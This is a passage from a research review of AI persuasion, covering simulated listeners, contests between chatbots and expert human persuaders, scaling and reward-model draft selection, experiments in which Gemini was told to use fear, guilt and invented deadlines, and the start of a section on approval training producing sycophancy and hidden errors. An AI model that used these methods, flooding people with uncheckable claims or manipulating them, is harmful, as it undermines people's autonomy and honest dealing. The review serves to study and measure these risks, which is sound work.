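| Listener with numerical beliefs | 81.3 | 6.9 points less | 6th |

A persuader trained on either of the first two listeners could do well by repeating itself, and would then probably do badly with people. The third listener reduces this problem, but it wasn't clearly better at predicting what particular people would believe. Its average error was 0.143 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for the other two and 0.151 for predictions based on real people who had started with similar beliefs. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot result because the differences are so small.

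There is some evidence that simulated listeners can stand in for real people. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) built simulated versions of people from their descriptions of themselves, then had the same AI debate both the people and the simulations. A judge model scored the AI's performance 7.85 with the real people and 7.50 with the simulated ones. But the judge rated transcripts, so its scores may not reflect how far anyone's beliefs moved. The AI also hadn't trained on the simulations, so it had no chance to learn their particular weaknesses.

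Little of this research measures whether a persuader that has improved against simulated people also persuades real people more. Even a "human evaluation" may not test this. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) studies requests for donations, but its human annotators compared pairs of conversations and picked the response they preferred, and were not asked to donate. Moore and colleagues leave transfer from simulated to real listeners to future work, so there is still no good general estimate of how much of the gain carries over. In the game with two squares, the effect was about a quarter smaller with real people, but predicting a choice between left and right is much easier than predicting a reply in conversation.

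### Why text is harder to optimise than a picture

A computer can calculate how to adjust all 150,528 values of a small colour image at once, each by an arbitrarily small amount. Words don't allow such small changes, because no word is 1% of the way from "sound" to "failing". With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a ten-word message has about 200,000 variants that differ by a single word, and most of them make no sense.

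A program can represent words as lists of numbers and calculate which changes to the numbers would help, but the result still has to be real words. Tuckute and colleagues tried this with two participants. The altered sentences raised the response of the participants' language network by 57%, but attempts to lower it failed, and the sentences often resembled lists of unconnected words. Reinforcement learning avoids some of this difficulty because the language model writes whole messages, usually fluent ones, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. But it needs many attempts, and someone or something has to respond to each one.

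Simulated people can respond quickly, but *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) lists several problems with them: bias, behaviour that drifts during a conversation, and sensitivity to the wording of their instructions. They may also be too cooperative. In *DiPS* (2026), an AI urged simulated residents to evacuate. The residents revealed their main concerns in stages, as the researchers had set them up to do, but a real resident might never mention what is keeping her at home.

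A surrogate's predictions are also less reliable in situations unlike those in its training data, and an adversary may do best by creating such situations. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their surrogates very small, with 3 to 10 units, to try to limit this problem. They also suggest repeatedly testing the adversary on people and retraining the surrogate on the results. For a persuader, each repetition would require new conversations with people.

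Conversations with real people take time. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a persuasion tournament that produced 9,475 live conversations in three weeks. At that rate, 324,000 conversations, one for each game that Dezfouli and colleagues simulated to choose their first adversary, would take about two years. People's answers also vary a lot. Suppose that changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and that one version of a message works 1 point better than another. A researcher would need about 6,300 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so this one comparison would take more conversations than the whole tournament produced. A company with millions of users could collect the data much faster, and researchers have already rewarded models for persuading real participants.

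Researchers also can't rerun a conversation with the same person, whereas participants in the image experiments could compare two versions of a photograph side by side. Researchers can ask a listener about her belief after every message to see which one changed it, though Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions may change how she answers.

Rewarding each message separately also discourages strategies whose benefits come later. *ToMAP* split conversations into single turns and rewarded the immediate shift in attitude, because training a persuader over several rounds was difficult. In the money-sharing game, a partner that tried only to maximise its earnings in the current round would return nothing in the first round, and the participant would probably invest less from then on.

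## AI against expert human persuaders

In typed conversation, commercial chatbots already change strangers' minds more than expert humans do, even when the chatbots have only written instructions and no special training against a simulated listener. Hackenburg and colleagues showed this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. On policy questions, the AI beat every group of human persuaders by 4.6 to 8.2 percentage points. Much of its lead probably came from how much information it could deliver in a few minutes. If so, reading speed limits how much more persuasive it could become in a conversation of that length.

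### The human persuaders

The researchers recruited 295 human persuaders. The least experienced were members of the public who take part in online studies for pay. Others had won a four-round persuasion tournament that the researchers ran beforehand to find talented amateurs. The group also included debaters from world championships and 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations for various causes over their careers.

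The experts could win bonuses of £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. They chose which issues to argue and researched them in advance. The debaters each held about five practice conversations with real participants, roughly an hour and a half in total. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead. People with nothing to gain would have been easier to beat, so a lead over them would have been weaker evidence of the AI's ability.

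The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three policy experiments, the researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information. Topics included whether Britain should return the Parthenon Marbles, keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age.

A program randomly matched each participant on arrival with an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that discussed something neutral. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The two sides took turns writing, and the participant could leave after the second turn.

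| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | Ordinary users of a research website | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Best performers over four online rounds | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship competitors | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each | 5.9 |

These leads are large compared with the humans' own effects. The canvassers moved people 6.9 points more than the neutral conversation did, and the AI moved them a further 5.9, so the canvassers had little more than half the AI's effect. In the experiments with debaters, the AI's average effect was about 14 points, which puts the debaters' at roughly 9. That is more than the canvassers achieved, but the canvassers competed in a separate experiment, so the comparison between the two groups is only rough.

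In the second experiment, the AI beat the debaters again, even though they had a coaching tool that let them practise against it, review their past results and see what it would have written at important moments.

Participants who left early can't explain the result either. In each experiment, between 3.5% and 5% of matched participants never gave a final answer, and in the first two experiments, more of these participants had human partners than AI partners. If people who disliked being argued with were more likely to leave one group than another, the averages would be misleading. The researchers recalculated the AI's leads under pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers, and it stayed ahead.

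Champion debaters and career canvassers are a reasonable stand-in for the best human persuaders, so the AI was superhuman in the strict sense, at least at typing to a stranger. Debaters normally speak, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that humans might do better in person, or with an audience that already knows and trusts them. However, they cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which careful, nonjudgmental listening over video added nothing. A friend's opinion probably carries extra weight, but adding a voice and a face may not be enough for humans to outperform the AI.

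The results might also have been different if participants had known they were talking to an AI. The researchers cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, though it tested written messages rather than conversations.

### Donations

A change of opinion doesn't always lead to action. In earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, an AI's effect on people's attitudes could be unrelated to its effect on their behaviour, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The fourth experiment therefore measured donations. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children and keep the rest.

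The AI competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers used only Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the previous experiments, and told it to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

In the first version of the paper, the AI raised the average donation by about 17 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the canvassers by about 6 pence. In the revised version, the AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers'. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more.

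Participants then rated their partner on seven techniques that might encourage giving, such as stirring their emotions or getting them to plan how they would donate. The AI scored higher on all seven, although the researchers had told it to use only one. It may have used the other six well, or participants who enjoyed the conversation may have rated everything about it highly, so these scores are weak evidence of which technique worked.

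Participants decided what to do with only £1, which they had just received, whereas the firm's real donors had given an average of about £36 each. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that such results may not carry over to ordinary donations. The experiment establishes that the AI could change what people did with money as well as what they said, but not that it could get anyone to make a sacrifice.

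### Why the AI did better

The AI wrote faster than the humans and at greater length. To test whether this explained its lead, the researchers added a version in the second experiment that aimed to match the debaters' typical length and speed in the first, with replies of 51 words after a delay of 92 seconds. The models didn't follow the length instruction reliably, so the researchers adjusted it every day to bring the overall average to the target.

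With these constraints, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, and the coached debaters matched it. This suggests that the AI was no better than a well-coached expert at choosing what to say in 51 words. Its advantage came from being able to write longer messages, and from not needing a minute and a half to type 51 words.

The researchers also used an automated system to count the factual claims in each conversation and check them against the web. It counted statements such as "the state pension age reached 66 in 2020" but not opinions such as "pensioners deserve better". The constraints reduced the average from about 37 claims per conversation to about 12.

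In the first two experiments, the number of claims, accurate or inaccurate, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across the human and AI groups. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was about one point. It favoured the AI or the humans depending on whether they included the constrained AI, and they could not distinguish it from zero in either case.

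The participants' ratings fit this explanation. They rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower than the unconstrained AI on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how much they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation. They also found the constrained AI more human, but this evidently didn't make up for the missing information.

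This is strong evidence that volume matters. The program assigned people at random to the constrained or unconstrained AI, so the constraints must have caused the fall in persuasion. But the constraints changed several things at once. A longer reply has room for more claims, and also for examples, a full answer to an objection and a clearer explanation. A reply that takes 92 seconds may also bore the reader.

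The link between claims and persuasion across groups rests on a fairly small number of groups, and the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random. A more capable model may make more claims and also choose better ones. In individual conversations, persuasion could also increase the number of claims, since someone who is warming to an argument may stay longer and read more of them. To find out whether the claims themselves persuade people, researchers would need to vary the number of claims at random while keeping length and speed the same.

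The design also favoured information in two ways. The researchers instructed the models to provide it, so a model that told moving stories instead might show a different pattern. They also disabled copying and pasting, and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. This kept AI-generated text out of the human messages, but it also kept the humans from using prepared answers, which might have made up some of the difference.

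If claims persuade people whether or not they are true, the supply of true facts does not limit a dishonest persuader. Participants could inspect the AI's reasons, as they could with honest persuasion, but 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation left about 23 seconds to read and reply to each one, which is too little time to check a fact properly. False claims delivered at this rate are manipulation, even though each one looks like an ordinary reason.

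### How much a person can read

Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of how far more information could take the AI. These are illustrations rather than findings.

Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount, the 4.2-point rise is about 2.6 points per doubling. Going from 37 claims to 74 would then add another 2.6 points, and so would going from 74 to 148. To double an effect of 14 points, the AI would need about 1,500 claims.

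Much depends on the assumption that each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount. If each extra claim added the same amount instead, going from 37 to 74 claims would add about 6 points. The logarithmic pattern is more plausible because people usually hear the strongest points first and later points often repeat them. The researchers also used a logarithmic scale in their analysis, but none of their experiments tested anything like 1,500 claims.

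A participant also has to read the AI's replies, which total about 1,900 words at 294 words a reply and about 6.5 turns. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the replies take about 8 minutes to read, more than half of a typical 14-minute conversation. A slow reader at 175 words a minute would need 11 minutes. Participants also need time to think and type their own replies.

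By the same arithmetic, a debater who writes 51 words a turn fills less than a minute and a half of reading time, and the other person spends about ten minutes waiting. The AI's lead over humans therefore came largely from using time that human persuaders had to leave empty. Once the AI has filled that time, it can't extend its lead further in this way.

If the AI filled all 14 minutes and the participant read continuously without replying, she would read about 3,300 words, containing about 64 claims at the same density. At 2.6 points per doubling of the number of claims, the extra claims would add only about 2 points.

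The AI could also pack its claims more tightly. The unconstrained AI made about one claim every 52 words, but the constrained AI made about one every 28. If the AI filled the whole 14 minutes at that density, it could make about 120 claims, which would add about 4.4 points. This assumes that people absorb dense text as well as ordinary text, which is unlikely.

A longer conversation would allow more claims but take longer to read. At the usual density, the 1,500 claims that might double the AI's effect would take up about 80,000 words, which is as long as a novel and would take more than five hours to read.

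Reading time therefore limits how much an AI can influence a person by supplying more information in one typed conversation. Better information could still increase its influence, since one claim that matters to a particular person may persuade them more than fifty that don't. The limit also doesn't apply to influence that depends on trust or habit. In the example of the politician and her adviser, the AI needed only a few messages because it had a record of good advice.

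### What was left after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants back, typically 10 months after the first two experiments and 5 months after the one with canvassers. The AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the original conversation, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

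The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. If they faded at the same rate as the AI's, the AI's lead over elite debaters would have shrunk from 4.6 points to about 0.7, leaving little difference between the two in their effect on participants' opinions.

The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, and people who return to a survey may differ from those who don't. With only one later measurement, it is also unclear whether the effect mostly disappeared within a week or declined steadily over the whole period. Linch points to a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Changes in beliefs about what happened may last longer than changes in opinions about policy, or two months may be too soon to see much fading.

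The fading of persuasive effects protects people less when they act soon after the conversation. A vote cast that afternoon still counts, and a charity still keeps a donation, even if the person later returns to their earlier view.

One experiment suggests that an AI's influence can weaken when it talks to the same person repeatedly, though repetition might also sustain or increase it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to ten quiz questions, each with two options. Some participants chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

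In 67.5% of cases, people chose the answer that Claude argued for, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was wider for wrong answers, where Claude succeeded 45.7% of the time and the humans 35.4%. But Claude's influence declined over repeated interactions, while the humans' did not. Liu and colleagues link the decline to people finding out that the AI was unreliable.

The theory of a rational listener predicts this decline, because people were learning how their partner selected its advice. But about half of the advice was wrong by design, and the quiz takers knew from the start that their partner might not be helpful. An AI that gave good advice nine times and lied only on the tenth would have given them much less reason to stop listening. The result shows that repeated contact can reduce an AI's influence, but only when the AI misleads people often enough for them to notice.

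### Why earlier studies found parity

Before these experiments, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched up to May 2025 for experiments that compared the two directly. They found seven suitable studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons.

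The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048 in favour of humans to 0.093 in favour of AI. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a difference of half a point, with an interval from about 1 point for humans to about 2 points for AI. The leads of 4.6 to 8.2 points in 2026 are well outside that range, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

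The 12 comparisons used models of different ages. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four used GPT-4 and three used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the running average moved from slightly favouring humans to very slightly favouring AI. But newer studies also used conversations more often, so this trend doesn't isolate the effect of better models.

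The format of the test may matter as much as the age of the model. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single written message, which was under 200 words in five cases. A person can spend hours on a message that short without the reader knowing, so the AI's speed gives it no advantage, and it can't deliver much more information than the human. Similar limits applied when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' pace.

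Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar result against stronger opponents in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. In their experiment with 4,955 people, GPT-4's written messages on American political issues were about as persuasive as those of human experts, and more persuasive on some issues. If GPT-4 could match experts in a short message, a newer model might well be more persuasive than an expert in a conversation where it can write several times as much.

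The meta-analysis supports this explanation only weakly. When format was analyzed alone, the difference between conversations and single messages was 0.05 standard deviations and could easily have been chance. In a model that also accounted for the topic and the AI system, conversation had a large advantage of 0.49. But that model estimated six numbers from 12 comparisons, and none of the health studies used a conversation, so it had little basis for separating the effect of format from that of topic. It also rated GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may fit chance patterns in the data.

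The studies also measured different things. Some asked people how effective a message seemed. Liu and colleagues instead recorded which answers people chose when money depended on it (an earlier version of their experiment is among the seven). Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. An average near zero can therefore include some tests that the AI won and others that humans won.

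Old models and short messages can't fully explain why AI and humans were about equally persuasive. Nearly half of the participants came from a single study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, in which people discussed politics with Claude 3.7 Sonnet over several turns. That model was months old when the search ended, and the format allowed it to reply at length. The overall average still stayed close to zero with this study included, so an AI's lead in conversation probably also depends on its instructions and on what the humans it is compared with are doing.

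## What makes AI persuasion stronger, and where gains level off

The studies that found parity and those that found AI more persuasive differed in the model, its training, its instructions and the topic all at once. Other experiments have varied these one at a time. Most of the gains they found are only a few percentage points, and some shrink quickly, though a small gain doesn't always mean listeners have reached a limit.

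### Model size

Researchers usually measure a language model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 24 models, the smallest with 70 million parameters. The developers of the two largest, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, haven't published their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. The 25,982 participants each read either one message, written by a model or a human, or no message, and then gave their opinion.

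A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but each extra parameter added less. On the curve the researchers had planned to fit, each doubling in size adds about 0.9 points, so going from 1 billion parameters to 2 billion adds as much as going from 100 billion to 200 billion. Some models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the two largest, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

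A logarithmic curve keeps rising. When the researchers tried other curves, the best fit was log-logistic, which flattens towards a maximum. It predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters, a hundred times the assumed size of the largest, would gain only 1.25 points. A power law, which has no maximum, predicts a gain of perhaps 5 points. One standard measure of fit favours the log-logistic curve fairly clearly. But when the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its result from the others, the average errors were similar, at 1.40 and 1.51 points. The data therefore show that gains slow down, but it is less clear whether they stop.

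The researchers tentatively suggest that larger models are more persuasive because they more reliably complete the basic task. They gave each message up to three points for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Models that averaged two points or less persuaded nobody, while the two largest had perfect scores. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasion. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language didn't predict it either.

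If this explanation is right, the curve flattens because large models already write coherent arguments and can't get any better at that. But a competent argument and a brilliant one both score three points, so the score can't be used to tell whether better arguments would persuade more people. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that some other ability, which they didn't measure, may improve along with the score.

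Model size can matter more in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for an average of nine minutes. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same models. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model increased persuasion by about 1.6 points, or 1.8 points among models the researchers had adapted for conversation in the same way.

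Newer commercial models didn't clearly follow this pattern. Among models that AI companies trained with their own methods, a tenfold increase added an estimated 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. Size may still help these models, but differences in their training make its effect hard to see.

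### Training and instructions

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are probably the same size. That gain is slightly more than the researchers would expect from using a hundred times as much computation. The versions differed in their post-training, in which a developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to respond as the developer wants.

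Hackenburg and colleagues then trained models specifically to persuade. In one method, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

The other method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two Llama models, which anyone can download and modify. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the earlier version of GPT-4o. A group without the money to train a large model could therefore make a small one fairly persuasive.

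Commercial models gained only 0.6 points from the same method. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from.

Choosing among drafts also has diminishing returns. If the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical draft, the best of 20 is 1.9 better, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 better. These figures hold only if the reward model always recognises the best draft. The gains would therefore level off even if listeners could be persuaded much further. Reinforcement learning could avoid this limit because it isn't restricted to replies the model already writes.

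Instructions made about as much difference as the reward model did for the Llama models. The researchers randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies, including a basic instruction to be as persuasive as it could. An instruction to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a 27% increase. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging. These results fit the later contests with human experts, in which the number of claims accounted for most of the AI's lead.

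| Change | Average gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 |
| Later version of GPT-4o instead of the earlier one | 3.5 |
| Reward model, with open Llama models | 2.3 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.3 (may be chance) |
| Instruction to supply information | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

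Several of these gains came with a loss of accuracy. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all the AI's claims as accurate. For the later version of GPT-4o, this share was 62% when it was told to supply information and 78% under other instructions. Its share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than the earlier version's. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2 points, while imitation training raised it by 5 points and had no clear effect on their persuasiveness.

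The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. After adjusting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that more inaccurate claims increased persuasion. They also told one Llama model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying works.

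### Instructions to manipulate

Google DeepMind tested a wider range of manipulative techniques in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). Participants considered a public policy, divided a sum of money between two fictitious investment funds, or chose between two fictitious food supplements.

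About a third of the participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to steer them towards one option by manipulative means, such as provoking fear or guilt, inventing a deadline, or making them doubt their own perception. Another third talked to the same model, which had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The rest read cards that favoured one option. The researchers recorded whether people changed their minds or became surer of their original view, and whether they then acted on their view, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

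In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both models usually influenced people more than the cards did, but the two models didn't differ significantly on any policy outcome. On investments, the manipulative version more often strengthened views people already held, but it didn't change more minds or get more people to stake their bonus. On supplements, it changed more minds than the other version.

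Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less influence, while maligning other people or groups and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause. The model may have used fear and guilt when participants were already resisting, in which case their resistance would explain the lower influence.

The experiments are better evidence about the effect of telling a model to manipulate than about the effect of manipulation itself. Even under those instructions, about 70% of the policy replies contained none of the eight techniques, so much of the comparison was between similar conversations. The main measure of changed minds also recorded only whether a person crossed the midpoint of the scale, so it could have missed larger shifts caused by a manipulative model.

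The size of the AI's advantage also depended on what the researchers compared it with. The AI looked least effective on supplements, where the cards were made to look like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues also found large differences between India and the other two countries, so a limit that seems to hold in one population may not hold in another.

### Personal information

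*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal information helps an AI persuade. Its 900 participants each argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant in ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

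GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81%, compared with a human who didn't have it. If 40% of people agreed more with their opponent after debating a human, an 81% rise in the odds would bring that to about 55%. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, too small an increase to distinguish from chance.

Personal information may have made GPT-4 much more persuasive, or it may not have helped at all. In the corrected analysis in *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), the information raised GPT-4's odds of persuading someone by 49%, with a 95% interval from −3% to +128%. The original article had reported a significant difference, but the correction withdrew that finding because of a calculation error. The result that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than humans still stands.

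Studies of political persuasion have mostly found little or no benefit:

- In their much larger set of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average gain of 0.4 points, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point.
- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant difference between GPT-4's tailored and generic messages.
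- Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly better than a generic message.

However, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when it matched them to the reader's psychological profile. Their seven small studies had 1,788 participants in total. The disagreement may come partly from what each study counted as personal information. A personality profile may help an AI choose an advertisement's tone, but someone's age and education give it little idea of which argument about pensions will convince her.

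In a conversation, the listener can also supply the most useful information herself. If she says she opposes a higher pension age because her father did heavy manual work, the AI can respond to that without knowing anything else about her. This would help explain why giving the AI personal details adds so little. Hackenburg and colleagues' simplest method gave the AI the listener's starting opinion and her reasons for it. Methods that added nine demographic and political details, and trained the models to use them, had similarly small effects.

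These results don't show how much more persuasive an AI could become with access to years of someone's messages, or to a record of which arguments had changed their mind. That would depend largely on whether the person makes predictable mistakes, as with the prosecutor and the judge.

### Which beliefs move

How far people move also depends on the belief. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 then argued against that evidence. This reduced their belief by 20%, which would be 16 points for someone who began at 80 on a 100-point scale.

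AI shifted candidate preferences much less in the United States. In Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, about two months before the 2024 election. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the pro-Trump AI moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Brewminate, an online magazine, reports the second shift as more than two points.

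Brewminate reports larger average shifts, of about ten points, when the researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the AI discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising, by comparison, shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

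One likely reason for these differences is how much people had already heard about each topic. Suppose a person's opinion on a question is the average of all the considerations she has taken in, each scored from 0 to 100. If she has 20 considerations averaging 40, and an AI adds five that each score 100, her opinion rises to 52. If she starts with 100 considerations averaging 40, the same five raise it only to about 43. Most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris, and probably much less about psychedelics. The AI could argue equally well in both cases and still change opinions of the candidates much less.

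The single-message experiment on ten policies fits this explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), reports a relatively small effect on affirmative action, which has long been argued about nationally, and a much larger one on privatising veterans' healthcare. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people tend to be easier to persuade on issues that get less attention.

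Conspiracy theories complicate this, because believers may have thought about them for years. But these beliefs often rest on particular factual claims, such as that a building couldn't have collapsed in a certain way, and an AI that knows the subject can answer them one by one. A preference for a candidate may rest on party loyalty, values or a sense of who is on one's side, which correcting facts doesn't change. Vargiu and Nai report that the election chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than personality, and when they gave specific evidence.

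People can oppose a policy without having a settled view of it, and if they haven't thought about it much, they may be easy to persuade. In the election experiments, people who opposed a candidate moved more than those who already supported her, who had less room to move. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, GPT-4 with personal information no longer had a statistically significant advantage on topics where opinions were strongest. However, the estimate there was still a 64% rise in the odds, with an interval from −15% to +216%, which is too uncertain to establish that strong opinions reduced the effect.

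An AI's persuasiveness also depends on how people see it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. An AI that openly argues for a candidate may meet the same resistance, and participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

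### When a flat result is a true ceiling

Stronger persuaders may stop producing larger effects because one conversation can only influence listeners so much. It may also be that ratings have reached the end of the scale, that the test didn't let the better persuader use its abilities, or that the AI wasn't trained to persuade.

People who already agree have little room to move further up the scale, so people who initially disagree are a better test of how far persuasion can go. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the effect of combining the most persuasive AI model, training, instructions and use of personal information. They estimated a shift of 15.9 points overall, compared with 9.4 for the average combination, and a shift of 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Someone who began at 25 on the 100-point scale and moved 26.5 points would end just past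 the middle, so the end of the scale can't explain why they moved no further.

The single-message experiment was a weak test of what large models can do, because a 200-word message leaves little room for a better persuader to do better and no chance to respond to objections. The models also had no special training in persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that the apparent ceiling of about 12 points could be higher with such training, even if further increases in size brought little benefit. Their result is good evidence that making ordinary models bigger won't make short political messages much more persuasive, but it doesn't set a limit on how persuasive conversations or models trained to persuade can be.

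The strongest hint of a ceiling comes from comparing results from 2025 and 2026. In the later contests with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues used mostly newer commercial models, instructed to supply information but not trained to persuade. These models moved people by roughly 13 to 14 points, more than the 2025 average of 10.6 for the same kind of instruction but below the estimated maximum of 15.9. Ordinary models may therefore be approaching a limit of around 15 points for a conversation of ten or fifteen minutes, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different policies and participants. A more direct test would be to train the newest models to persuade and try them on the earlier issues with people who initially disagree. If the effect stayed near 26 points, a limit for conversations of that length would be much more plausible.

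## What training on human approval teaches a model about people

Few chatbots have had special training in persuasion, but companies train nearly all of them to give answers that people rate highly. There is good evidence that this training can make models agree with users too readily, and weaker evidence that it makes them better at hiding their errors.

### How ratings change a model's answers

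In RLHF, the reward model usually learns from people's choices between two answers to the same question. In the most common version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between the scores it gives them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score.

If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%.

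Next, the developer trains the language model to

maximise (average score) − λ × (drift from the original model).

Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives. The drift is zero if training has changed nothing. The penalty weight, λ, determines how large the penalty is for a given amount of drift. Without a penalty, the model might repeat an odd answer that the reward model overrates.

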